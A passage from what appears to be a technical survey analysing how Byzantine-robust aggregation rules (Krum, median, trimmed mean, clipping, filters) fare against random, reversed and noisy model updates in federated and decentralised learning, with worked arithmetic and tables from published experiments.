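Guessing at random gives 10%, so the trimmed mean did no better than the mean. Al-Masri attributes this to large updates that dominate what remains after trimming. That cannot happen if the server removes at least three values at each end, because every remaining value then lies within the honest range. The server probably removed fewer. In a quarter of the coordinates, all three random values would fall at the same end, so removing only two from each end would leave one of them in the average. Random replacement is good at exposing this mistake because even one remaining random value can be far larger than any honest one.

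*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on decentralised learning, calls random replacement the easiest attack for a distance filter to reject. In its method, SketchGuard, each participant compares short summaries of its neighbours' models with a summary of its own, and downloads a full model only if its summary is close enough. The amount of data transferred therefore shows how many models the filter rejected. With 30% of 50 participants Byzantine, traffic fell to 0.70 times that of a full exchange, as expected if the filter rejected every random model. Under two calibrated attacks, traffic did not fall, because the filter accepted the Byzantine models.

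Participants can also reject random models by measuring error on their own data instead of distance. In *FedSharp*, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) arranged 100 participants in a ring and had 33 of them send normally distributed entries with standard deviation 1 in place of their models. They tested Basil, an earlier method in which each participant continues from whichever received model has the lowest error on its own data. Basil rejected all the random models. Its accuracy still deteriorated during training, but it also deteriorated without Byzantine participants, because the simulated radio links added noise to every model. Without that attack-free comparison, the decline could have been mistaken for an effect of the attack.

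### Short random vectors

The wide margins above come from the standard deviation of 200. To hide among honest gradients, a random vector must be about as short as they are. With 80,000 entries, that requires a very small standard deviation, since even a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a length of about 28.

Suppose the Byzantine participants go further and send vectors that are almost zero. Let $D$ be the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient $g$, so that two honest gradients lie about $\sqrt{2}\,D$ apart. Each Byzantine message now has five fellow messages practically on top of it. Krum counts 12 neighbours, so the other seven are honest, each at a squared distance of $D^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2$. An honest message surrounded by honest neighbours has a score of $12 \times 2D^2$. Krum prefers the Byzantine message when

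$$7\,(D^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2) < 24\,D^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lVert g \rVert < 1.56\,D .$$

With small batches, this is likely to hold for much of training. (Once $\lVert g \rVert$ falls below $D$, the nearest neighbours of honest messages also include Byzantine ones, but the Byzantine score stays lower.) When it holds, the server takes a step of almost zero length, and training stalls without any sudden change to the model. This is consistent with Krum's theorem, because with these numbers its proof requires a gradient more than 14 times as long as $D$.

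Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning*, report a similar dependence on size. They trained with 50 participants, up to 24 of them Byzantine, and used standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 200. Krum did best when the random vectors lay far from the honest ones, and they warn that its accuracy suffers when the vectors resemble the honest ones. Some of their settings gave the random entries a mean of $-10^8$, which makes it a different attack on the coordinate-wise median because every random value then falls below the honest ones. In the running example, the median would sit between the 4th and 5th lowest of the 14 honest values in every coordinate, always below the honest median.

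When participants send full parameters, the distance between an almost-zero vector and an honest model is about the length of that model. Rangwala and colleagues used the filter BALANCE, which accepts a neighbour's model if it lies within a certain radius of the participant's own model $w$. With its standard settings, the radius shrinks from $2\lVert w \rVert$ to $0.74\lVert w \rVert$ over training. At the start, BALANCE accepts a random vector up to 1.73 times as long as $w$, and it accepts an almost-zero vector for the first 69% of the rounds. If 30% of the accepted neighbours send almost-zero vectors, and a participant gives its own model half the weight, its weights shrink by about 15% per round. So BALANCE rejects random models easily only if the experimenter makes them long.

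### Random vectors centred on honest values

The attacker can also draw random values that match the mean and spread of the honest messages. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* includes such an attack as a control. For each parameter, the attacker fits a normal distribution to the values in all participants' honest local models and draws the Byzantine values from it. Such a vector is typically about as far from an honest model as two honest models are from each other, so a distance filter can't easily distinguish it from them.

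It also does little harm. With 20 of 100 participants Byzantine, averaged over 50 trials, this attack changed the test error as follows:

| Model and dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 14% → 13% | 12% → 11% | 13% → 13% |
| Neural network, MNIST | 11% → 10% | 6% → 7% | 6% → 6% |
| Neural network, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% → 16% | 10% → 10% | 9% → 12% |
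| Neural network, CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 29% → 30% | 17% → 25% | 17% → 20% |

Only the trimmed mean on the tissue images shows a substantial loss. In most other cases the random values have the right centre, so they mainly add noise, and averaging or taking a median removes much of it.

An attacker who draws independent random numbers therefore faces a trade-off. Long vectors would do great damage but are easy to reject, while vectors that resemble honest messages are accepted but add almost no bias. *Bristle (2021)* describes a similar trade-off for noise added to a model. Almost-zero gradients partly avoid it because they are centred near zero rather than around the honest gradients' centre.

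### The same attack with one message changed

The squared-distance version of the medoid passes the test in the running example, yet Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluders can defeat it. Changing one message turns the harmless attack into theirs. Five Byzantine participants send random vectors as before, and the sixth sends the average of the other 19 messages. The honest gradients barely affect that average, so the sixth participant needs to know only what its five accomplices send.

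The Byzantine worker's message is about 6,700 away from the honest ones. Its squared distances to the other messages add up to 15.2 billion, against 16.0 billion for an honest message, so the server selects it. If the accomplices make their standard deviation ten times as large, the error also grows tenfold, and they can increase it without limit. The medoid with unsquared distances withstands the same attack because the distances add up to about 290,000 for an honest message and 363,000 for the Byzantine one.

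Random replacement cannot distinguish these two rules, although only one has bounded error. Passing the test shows that a rule avoids the mean's kind of failure, in which any large outlier moves the output in proportion to its size. It doesn't show how the rule handles large messages that support one another, or small ones that are all biased in the same direction. In Al-Masri's experiment, Multi-Krum was among the best rules under random replacement, with 72.6% accuracy. Under small shifts modelled on A Little Is Enough, it came last with 38.7%, while the undefended mean reached 68.1%.

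## What does sending the reversed message reveal?

Random vectors have no common direction, so robust rules largely cancel or discard them. Reversed gradients do share a direction, since on average they point towards a larger error. The damage depends on the multiplier $c$ in $B_i = -c\,V_i$ and on whether the Byzantine participants each reverse their own gradient or all send the same vector.

### How the multiplier changes the mean

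The earlier formula for the mean, $1 - (1+c)f/n$, also applies here. Six reversed gradients out of 20 multiply the honest step by 0.4 when $c = 1$, by 0 when $c = 7/3$ and by $-0.5$ when $c = 4$. With $c = 1$, a model that needs 200 rounds without an attack might need about 500. A 2,000-round experiment could therefore show almost no loss of accuracy, even though the server uses the undefended mean.

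Reversal reduces the signal in the average but not the noise. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of an honest gradient in one coordinate. With $c = 1$, the average keeps only 40% of the signal, while its standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22s$, the same as without an attack. The 20 participants therefore give about the same signal-to-noise ratio as three honest ones, which may be enough for an easy task.

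### Why the median shifts by a fixed amount

In a coordinate where the true gradient is positive and much larger than the noise, all six reversed values lie below all 14 honest ones. The median of the 20 values is then the midpoint of the 4th and 5th lowest honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, these two lie on average 0.66 and 0.46 standard deviations below the honest mean, so the median shifts down by about $0.56s$ whether $c$ is 5 or $10^{20}$.

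The trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.3$ shifts slightly more. It removes the six reversed values at the bottom and the six highest honest values, leaving the eight lowest honest values. Their average lies about $0.65s$ below the honest mean.

A shift of $0.56s$ hardly matters where the gradient is $10s$, but where the gradient is $0.3s$, the median becomes $-0.26s$ on average, and the weight moves the wrong way. With batches of 32 images, the noise probably exceeds the gradient in many coordinates. The share of Byzantine participants matters more here than the multiplier. With many participants, the median shifts by about $0.32s$ if 20% are Byzantine, $0.57s$ if 30% are, and $0.97s$ if 40% are.

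### Reversing one's own gradient or a shared one

In a noisy coordinate, the six reversed values fall on the same side only if the attackers' gradient estimates have the same sign. An attacker that uses only its own noisy gradient often gets the sign wrong, and its reversed value then pushes the median in the right direction. When all the attackers send one shared vector, their values always fall on the same side. If they compute that vector by summing many gradients, they also get the sign right more often.

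Suppose they reverse the sum of $m$ gradients and multiply it by a very large number. With normally distributed noise, the expected median in coordinate $k$ is

$$g_k - 0.56\,s\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m}\,\frac{g_k}{s}\right) - 1\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bracket measures how reliably the attackers know the sign. The table gives the expected output as a multiple of $g_k$ when the noise is much larger than the gradient.

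| What the six Byzantine participants send | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each reverses its own gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| All send the reversed sum of their own six gradients | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| All send the reversed sum of the 14 honest gradients | −0.67 | −0.94 |

When participants reverse only their own gradients, the median still makes progress in these coordinates, however large the multiplier $c$ is. A larger multiplier helps the defence slightly. With $c = 1$ the expected median is about $0.4\,g_k$, the same as for the mean, because the reversed values lie among the honest ones. With a very large $c$ they lie far outside the honest values and affect the median only by being above or below it.

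The omniscient attack, in the last row, reverses the median's expected output wherever the gradient is smaller than about $0.53s$. It does the same to the geometric median when $\lVert g \rVert$ is below about $0.37D$, where $D$ is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one.

### The omniscient attack of 2018

These calculations fit most of what Xie and colleagues found under their omniscient attack, which uses a multiplier of $-10^{20}$. The table includes two rules that they tested against the same attack in *Phocas*.

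| Rule | Outcome on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Mean around median | as good as training without an attack |
| Phocas | as good as training without an attack |
| Multi-Krum | slightly worse |
| Krum | slower, but reached the same accuracy |
| Coordinate-wise median | converged to a bad solution |
| Trimmed mean | converged to a bad solution |
| Geometric median | converged to a bad solution |
| Mean | failed |
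| Medoid | failed |

The four rules that survived discard the Byzantine messages completely. Mean around median keeps the 14 values nearest to the median. Since the Byzantine values are enormous, these are the 14 honest values, and the output is the honest mean. Under Krum, each of the six identical Byzantine messages has five others at distance zero, but Krum counts 12 neighbours, so at least seven of them are honest and extremely far away.

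The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of extreme values, but those values still affect which honest values end up in the middle. Xie and colleagues attribute the median's difficulty to larger variance, which slows convergence. The calculation above suggests that the cause is instead the omniscient attack's consistent push against the gradient. In a noisy coordinate, the typical size of the median's output is about $0.43s$ under this attack, only slightly more than the $0.40s$ under random replacement, which the median withstood.

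The medoid's failure is harder to explain. Let $L$ be the distance between the honest messages and the Byzantine group. An honest message is at distance $L$ from six Byzantine messages, so its total distance to the other messages is about $6L$. A Byzantine message is at distance $L$ from 14 honest ones, so its total is about $14L$. The medoid should therefore be an honest message, even if the distances are squared.

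The cause may be the numerical overflow mentioned earlier. If the software squared the differences in 32-bit numbers, every message's total distance became infinite, and the medoid's choice depended on how the code handled ties. Krum would not have had this problem, because an honest message's 12 nearest neighbours are all honest and at ordinary distances. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it makes the result weak evidence against the medoid.

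Rounding may also have affected the geometric median, which software can only approximate. Xie and colleagues use a lemma that bounds the effect of this approximation. If the total distance exceeds its minimum by a fraction $\epsilon$, the result may lie further from the honest messages by up to $\epsilon$ times that minimum, divided by $n - 2f$. Here that is about $0.75\,\epsilon L$. Even with $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, the allowed error is trillions of times the length of the summed honest gradient. The geometric median's failure could come from the shift, the approximation or both. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean only sort numbers and average moderate ones, so their results are easier to trust.

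### Small multipliers are worse for Krum

The factor of $10^{20}$ makes the reversed gradients easy for Krum to reject. Reversed gradients that are shorter than honest ones are harder to reject. Suppose each Byzantine participant multiplies its own gradient by $-c$, with $c < 1$. The squared distance between two Byzantine messages is then about $2c^2D^2$, compared with $2D^2$ between two honest ones. Between a Byzantine and an honest message, it is about $(1+c^2)D^2 + (1+c)^2\lVert g\rVert^2$.

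A Byzantine message counts five Byzantine and seven honest neighbours. An honest message with only honest neighbours has a score of $24D^2$. Krum therefore prefers the Byzantine message when

$$10c^2D^2 + 7\left[(1+c^2)D^2 + (1+c)^2\lVert g\rVert^2\right] < 24D^2 ,$$

which simplifies to

$$\lVert g\rVert < 1.56\,D\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{1+c}} .$$

When $\lVert g \rVert$ is small enough that honest messages also have Byzantine neighbours, the Byzantine score is still lower. Setting $c = 0$ gives the limit for the almost-zero vectors discussed earlier. With $c = 0.5$, Krum selects a reversed gradient whenever $\lVert g\rVert$ is below about $0.9D$, and the model moves uphill at half the normal speed. The mean would still move it downhill, at 55% of the normal speed. Multi-Krum, averaging 12 messages, would include all six Byzantine messages and move the model downhill at only 25% of the normal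 speed.

With $c = 1$, honest and reversed messages have nearly the same Krum score if the gradient is small compared with the noise. Krum then picks a reversed gradient in about 30% of rounds, and its average progress is roughly $0.4\,g$, no better than the mean's. Above $c = 1$, the reversed messages are more spread out than the honest ones, and Krum rejects them more often as $c$ grows. A test that only raises $c$ therefore moves away from the lower values at which Krum is vulnerable. The inner-product manipulation attack exploits this vulnerability by sending a small negative multiple of the honest average.

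Clipping, by contrast, weakens only large multipliers. If the limit equals the honest length, the mean keeps 40% of its progress at any multiplier above 1. If the limit is three times the honest length, an attacker can use $c = 3$ in full, and the mean moves backwards at 20% of normal speed. The limit has to stay below 2.33 honest lengths to keep the mean moving forwards. A fixed limit can become too loose during training, because honest gradients usually shrink.

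Whether a distance filter on full parameters rejects a reversed model also depends on the multiplier. If two participants have nearly the same model $w$, the reversed model $-cw$ lies about $(1+c)\lVert w\rVert$ away. With the shrinking radius that Rangwala and colleagues used, BALANCE accepts a reversed model with $c = 0.5$ for the first 29% of the rounds, but rejects one with $c = 1$ almost immediately. In their experiments, BALANCE accepted only the two calibrated attacks among the standard ones, so it must have rejected the sign-flipped models. They describe these as scaled negations of the sender's own model but do not give the scale, which determines how difficult the test was.

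### Heterogeneous data can make an unscaled reversal destructive

The formula for the mean assumes that all participants estimate the same gradient. If they hold different kinds of data, the attack can reverse training on some classes and only slow it on others. Let $p$ be the share of a class's examples that Byzantine participants hold. The weight of that class in the average is then proportional to

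$$(1-p) - c\,p = 1 - (1+c)\,p .$$

With $c = 1$, the server trains the model to get a class wrong if Byzantine participants hold more than half of that class's examples, even when they are a minority overall.

This probably explains a striking result in the experiments of Parsa and colleagues, who trained on MNIST with 200 participants and an unscaled inverse attack. They divided the participants into ten groups of 20, one for each digit, and sent each image to its digit's group with probability $q$, or otherwise to one of the other nine groups at random. They also chose the malicious participants group by group. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

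| Rule | 20% malicious, $q = 0.6$ | 40% malicious, $q = 0.6$ | 40% malicious, $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 80.4% | 76.9% | 61.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.7% | 83.9% | 52.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 90.6% | 84.4% | 52.4% |
| Geometric median | 90.7% | 60.9% | 10.0% |
| Bulyan | 91.3% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| Learned weights (their method) | 91.9% | 91.6% | 87.4% |

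With 40% malicious participants and $q = 0.6$, the mean's accuracy falls to the level of guessing. The simple formula predicts that the mean should still learn, keeping 20% of its progress, compared with 60% when 20% of participants are malicious. The accuracy falls because four whole groups are malicious and hold about 73% of the images of their four digits, so the average gradient pushes the model to misclassify those digits. A multiplier of just 0.36 would be enough to cancel the training on them.

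When 20% of participants are malicious, they hold about 64% of the images of two digits. A model that gets two digits wrong and the rest right scores about 80%, not far above the mean's 74.1%. Parsa and colleagues report that the mean's accuracy was much higher when they picked malicious participants at random, which supports this explanation. It is therefore hard to interpret an experiment without knowing who holds which data, even if the multiplier is given.

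Heterogeneous data also hurt the robust rules by increasing $s$ and $D$. Larger batches reduce the noise within each participant's data but not the differences between participants. The median's shift therefore grows relative to the gradient, which fits the median's fall from 83.9% to 52.1% as $q$ rises. Bulyan did well with 40% malicious participants, although its theorem doesn't cover that many.

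### Decentralised learning

In decentralised experiments, attackers usually reverse the full model parameters. Peng and colleagues tested this with a multiplier of $-4$ and gave all participants similar data. Plain averaging failed, but every robust method did well, including two based on the trimmed mean.

However, their own methods needed different settings for different attacks. In these methods, each neighbour pulls on a participant's weights with the same strength however far away its model is. Peng and colleagues set this strength to 0.005 for the random-replacement attack and 0.0001 for the reversed models. The two results therefore do not show that one configuration withstands both attacks, and a participant that does not know which attack it faces cannot tell which value to use.

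Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) compared similar and heterogeneous data in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*. They trained a single-layer classifier on MNIST with ten honest and two Byzantine participants. Each Byzantine participant averaged the models of its neighbour's honest neighbours and sent that neighbour the negative of the average. In the heterogeneous case, every participant had images of only one digit.

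| Rule | Similar data: no attack → attack | One digit each: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 91.7% → 29.2% | 91.7% → 49.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.5% → 87.0% | 77.6% → 74.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7% → 86.1% | 91.7% → 72.0% |
| Geometric median | 91.7% → 87.1% | 89.3% → 8.4% |
| Krum | 90.7% → 91.1% | 17.5% → 10.1% |
| Centred clipping | 91.7% → 29.9% | 91.7% → 49.0% |
| Iterative outlier scissor | 91.7% → 91.7% | 91.7% → 91.7% |

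When participants have similar data, the results resemble those from 2018. Krum rejected the reversed models, while the medians and the trimmed mean lost four to six percentage points of accuracy. But a participant that trained alone reached 90.2%, so the median, at 87.0%, did worse than no cooperation. When each participant had only one digit, training alone reached only 10%, so cooperation was essential.

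Centred clipping, which shortens the difference between each received model and a reference model before averaging, did no better than the weighted mean. Wu and colleagues explain that such methods limit the size of a neighbour's influence but not its direction. Once the honest models agree, they hardly change one another, but a reversed model still moves them towards zero in every round. With heterogeneous data, clipping and the weighted mean both reached 48.99% accuracy, probably because the models had shrunk so much that even the reversed ones lay within the clipping radius.

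Wu and colleagues' iterative outlier scissor repeatedly removes the model farthest from the weighted average, then averages the rest. It lost almost nothing in either case, because a reversed model with a multiplier of 1 lies far from the honest ones.

The last column needs to be compared with the accuracies without an attack. Krum's accuracy was already down to 17.5% when every participant was honest, so the reversed models explain little of its 10.1% under attack. Krum copies a single model each time, which works badly when each participant has data for only one digit. The attack did cause the geometric median's fall from 89.3% to 8.4%.

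## What does adding noise to an honest message reveal?

In an additive-noise attack, the honest part of the message still reaches the server, so the mean keeps the whole training signal. By comparison, reversing six of 20 gradients leaves only 40% of it. All the damage in an additive-noise attack comes from the noise, and the amount depends mostly on whether the noise averages to zero.

### Random error and drift

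Let the noise in each coordinate have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the running example, six of 20 participants add such noise, so the mean of the messages is off by

$$\frac{6}{20}\,\mu + \frac{\sqrt{6}}{20}\,\sigma\,\xi \;\approx\; 0.3\,\mu + 0.12\,\sigma\,\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The six random parts partly cancel, but the six shifts do not.

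The same thing happens over time. Suppose the participants send updates or full parameters, so that the error goes straight into the model, and take $\mu = \sigma = 0.1$, as Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues did. If nothing corrects the errors, the random part grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the shift grows in proportion to it:

| Rounds | Random error per weight | Drift per weight |
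|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 3.0 |

After 100 rounds, the drift is about 24 times the random error. If 0.1 is the variance, as the same paper also states, the random error rises to 0.39, still far below the drift of 3.0. The paper's own experiment is milder, with two Byzantine participants out of 20 and ten rounds, which gives a drift of 0.1 and a random error of about 0.02.

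In real training, the gradient pulls a displaced weight back. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, calculate this for linear regression. If the attackers' messages carry a share $f_a$ of the total weight in the average, noise $\psi$ changes a participant's expected parameters after its next training step by

$$f_a\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_{j} \langle \psi, x_j\rangle\, x_j\Big]\right),$$

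where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the $x_j$ are the training inputs. The first term is the shift, and the second is the part of it that the step removes. If training removes 1% of the existing error each round, the drift in the example levels off at $0.03/0.01 = 3.0$ and the random error at about 0.09. If it removes 10%, they level off at 0.3 and 0.03. The correction limits the damage, but the drift stays much larger than the random error.

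For zero-mean noise that is independent of the data, the formula gives zero, however large $\sigma$ is. Large noise can still do harm, because the formula averages over many possible runs and a single run can stray far from that average. Adilova, Paul and Schlicht (2018), in *Introducing Noise in Decentralized Training of Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for linear models and then trained a linear model ten times at each noise level. More noise left the median accuracy unchanged but made the individual results vary more.

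Adilova and colleagues found that moderate noise in the weights of non-linear networks improved accuracy on new data when ten or more learners trained separately and periodically averaged their models. On MNIST, noise levels below 0.5 could help, while levels of 1 and above ruined the model. All the learners were honest, and the noise became weaker during training, so this was not an attack. But the result means that a weak zero-mean attack could leave the undefended mean as accurate as before, or slightly more accurate.

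### A bias need not be visible in the average

The server could easily detect a shift of 0.1 in every parameter by averaging all the entries of an update. In the smaller network of the running example, the average of 118,000 zero-mean noise values with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically differs from zero by only 0.0003. *Bristle* makes this point, then tests a variant in which the noise is centred slightly above zero for half of the parameters and slightly below for the other half. The average over all parameters no longer reveals the shift, but each weight still drifts as fast as before.

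The attackers do not have to agree on a pattern. If each of the six chooses its own random pattern of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ and adds it every round, the patterns partly cancel between participants but not over time, and the typical drift after 100 rounds is 1.2. An experimenter can cause the same drift by accident if the code resets the random number generator each round, because each participant then repeats its own noise vector. This noise has zero mean across the parameters, but with $\sigma = 0.1$ the error after 100 rounds is about 1.2 instead of 0.12.

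### What the biased attacks found

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared eight rules under noise with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1, which means a standard deviation of 0.32. Five of their 20 participants were Byzantine. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in two ways: for 6,000 rounds with one gradient per round, and for 600 rounds with updates from 50 local steps each. These are the accuracies for seven of the rules when all participants had similar data:

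| Rule | Gradients: no attack → noise | Updates: no attack → noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.4% → 10.0% | 80.2% → 10.0% |
| Centred clipping | 82.2% → 10.0% | 80.0% → 24.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8% → 10.0% | 80.7% → 75.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1% → 16.3% | 80.8% → 73.1% |
| Geometric median | 63.3% → 22.6% | 72.9% → 71.9% |
| Krum | 67.5% → 60.3% | 72.0% → 71.9% |
| Clipped clustering (their method) | 81.6% → 73.9% | 79.7% → 78.8% |

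Clipped clustering shortens long messages, groups them by direction and averages the largest group.

For the mean, the learning rates in the paper imply that each weight would drift by 9.4 over the whole gradient experiment and pick up a random error of 0.19, if nothing corrects them. In the experiment with updates, the figures are 15 and 0.87. The drift, which comes from the bias, is much larger than the random error in both experiments. But the random error alone might also have ruined the network, and an accuracy of 10% is not enough to separate their effects.

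The median's collapse is more surprising, because only a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. A small upward bias in the median can explain it. If the noise is much larger than the spread $s$ of the honest values in a coordinate, its mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.32 put about 62% of the noisy values above the honest ones and 38% below. On average, this moves the median of the 20 values up by about $0.10s$ in every coordinate and every round. Wherever the true gradient is negative but smaller in size than $0.10s$, the expected median has the wrong sign.

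The attack harms updates from 50 local steps less, probably because the signal adds up over the steps while much of the noise cancels. The median's shift is then smaller relative to the honest update. Zero-mean noise would push the median up as often as down. Li, Ngai and Voigt used only biased noise, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much of the collapse the bias caused.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) used the same noise with three Byzantine participants out of ten. On MNIST with mildly heterogeneous data, Multi-Krum averaged 98.2% accuracy during the attack, the coordinate-wise median 97.0%, the trimmed mean 36.7% and the mean 10.4%. The trimmed mean probably failed for the same reason as in Al-Masri's experiment. It removed only two values from each end, so one noisy value remained whenever all three fell on the same side of the honest values. If the noise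 is much larger than the honest spread, all three fall above the honest values in 24% of coordinates and below them in 5%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the median fell from 63.8% to 14.3%, while accuracy with Multi-Krum stayed at 63.4%. The noise has a length of about 114 in a model with 118,000 parameters, so Multi-Krum can easily reject the messages that contain it. The median still uses individual values from these messages, even though each message as a whole is obviously wrong.

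### The trade-off between damage and detection

For noise to pass a distance filter, it must be small compared with the differences between honest messages. If honest messages have a standard deviation of $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates, their squared distance from the honest centre is about $d s^2$. For a noisy message, it is about

$$d\,(s^2 + \sigma^2 + \mu^2) .$$

The filter therefore responds equally to a shift and to random noise of the same size. Their effects on the mean are very different, as the running example shows when nothing corrects the errors:

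| Noise from six participants | Squared distance, relative to an honest message | Random error after 100 rounds | Drift after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.2 $s$ | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.3s$, $\mu = 0$ | 1.09 | 2.3 $s$ | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0$, $\mu = 0.3s$ | 1.09 | 2.2 $s$ | 9 $s$ |
| $\sigma = 7.3s$, $\mu = 0$ | 54 | 9.2 $s$ | 0 |

Small zero-mean noise adds almost nothing to the errors that honest participants already make. Zero-mean noise does about as much damage as the small shift only when it is large enough to raise the squared distance to 54 times its normal value.

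Li, Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker's choice between doing little damage and risking exposure. According to *Bristle*, noise with a large variance can prevent convergence but is easy to detect, whereas noise centred slightly away from zero can prevent convergence even with a low variance. The attack A Little Is Enough exploits this by fitting its shift to the spread of honest messages in each coordinate.

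A filter strict enough to detect a 9% increase in squared distance may also exclude honest participants with unusual data. If the honest errors in 118,000 coordinates were independent, the squared distance would vary by only about 0.4% between honest participants, and a 9% increase would stand out. But real errors are correlated, and participants with unusual data send unusual messages. Li, Cheng and colleagues train a neural network to compress and reconstruct normal updates, then exclude every update whose reconstruction error is above the average. This threshold adapts to the noise in each round, but it excludes some participants even when all are honest, unless their reconstruction errors are equal.

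Other filters look at how a participant's messages change over time. *Detecting Untargeted Attacks and Mitigating Unreliable Updates in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method for mines that train a shared model. The server tracks averages of each mine's parameters over five rounds and treats unusually high variance as a sign of added noise. A constant shift adds no variance, so this check alone would miss it. The server also compares the size of the parameters with a threshold. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their time-based filter, which looks for abrupt changes. They therefore combine it with filters based on distance and direction, and accept a model only if it passes at least two of the three.

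### Why theorists like zero-mean noise

Zero-mean noise is convenient because its effect is easy to calculate. If the model already has an error $e$, and the attacker adds independent noise $Z$ with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e + Z\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term between the attack and the existing error disappears. For linear models, this allows exact formulas for the error over a whole training run.

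Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, use this model to analyse a method that gives each prediction an interval meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In each round, a participant shares only $M$ of its $D$ parameters, chosen at random. A Byzantine participant attacks with probability $p$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each parameter it shares. The expected squared length of the noise it sends is therefore

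$$p\,M\,\sigma^2 \quad\text{instead of}\quad p\,D\,\sigma^2 .$$

With the simulation's values of $D = 50$, $M = 15$, $p = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this is 0.3, compared with 1.0 under full sharing. The final error may not fall by the same factor, because sharing fewer parameters also slows learning. With 20 of 100 participants Byzantine, the simulated intervals were about 14% narrower than with full sharing.

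The calculation compares two methods under the same noise, so it is not a guarantee against every attacker. Lari and colleagues call the Gaussian model standard but note that a stronger adversary could adapt its noise if it saw which parameters were shared. In their example, multiplying the variance by $50/15 \approx 3.3$ would cancel the reduction. An attacker could do that without seeing which parameters were shared, since the model sets no limit on the variance.

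The same paper also illustrates the trade-off between damage and detection. After training, participants report how large the model's errors are on held-out data, and the server uses these reports to set the width of the intervals. When the 20 Byzantine participants added noise of variance 0.5 to their reports, the server's filter identified all of them. But the noise did little harm even without the filter. The intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time instead of 90% and were about 6% wider. Lari and colleagues warn that noise of variance 0.2 or less is harder to detect.

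### When honest messages are noisy too

The spread $s$ can come from transmission noise as well as from sampling the training data. In the ring of 100 participants that Sinha and colleagues simulated, the radio links add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. If an attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 before sending, the total standard deviation rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0112. The receiver can't easily tell this from an honest participant with a slightly worse connection.

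Link noise also builds up, because each participant starts from models that already contain noise from earlier transmissions. Near a minimum, the variance settles at about

$$v^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,q\,\eta\,h},$$

where $q$ is the number of received models that a participant averages, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ measures how strongly the gradient pulls a displaced weight back. In their experiments, the learning rate falls from 0.03 to about 0.002 over 500 rounds. With $h = 1$ and $q = 1$, the noise level at which a model settles therefore rises from about 0.04 per weight to 0.16. Averaging 33 models would reduce the latter to about 0.03.

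The noise in honest models can make a Byzantine model look better than an honest one. In a "hidden" attack, Byzantine participants send the average of the honest models with a large change to a single parameter. Averaging removes much of the noise, so these models often have a lower error than honest ones, and Basil, which chooses models by error, often selects them. On CIFAR-10, Basil did better under this attack than under random replacement, where it had only noisy honest models to use.

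FedSharp, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, catches the hidden attack using the ratio of a model's largest deviation from the median to its typical deviation. For normally distributed noise on their MNIST network, this ratio is about 4.8 at any noise strength, well below the threshold of 11.9. Additive noise would therefore pass this check, and FedSharp would have to reject the noisy model by its error on local data.

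That kind of check also depends on how good the honest models are. FedGreed ranks models by their error on a trusted dataset held by the server. On Fashion-MNIST with three noisy participants out of ten, it reached 87.7% accuracy with mildly heterogeneous data but only 19.4% with strongly heterogeneous data. Multi-Krum reached 79.8% in the strongly heterogeneous case. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest model trained on very skewed data can have as high an error on the server's dataset as a noisy one.

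Honest participants may also add noise to protect their private data. According to *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), this weakens the guarantee for every $(\alpha, f)$-resilient rule on strongly convex problems. After $T$ steps, the error is of order $d/T$ instead of $1/T$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) instead reduces the noise in honest gradients so that they lie closer together. This keeps the geometric median nearer to their mean and makes smaller amounts of added noise stand out.

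## What happens when the attacker chooses the size and direction with care?

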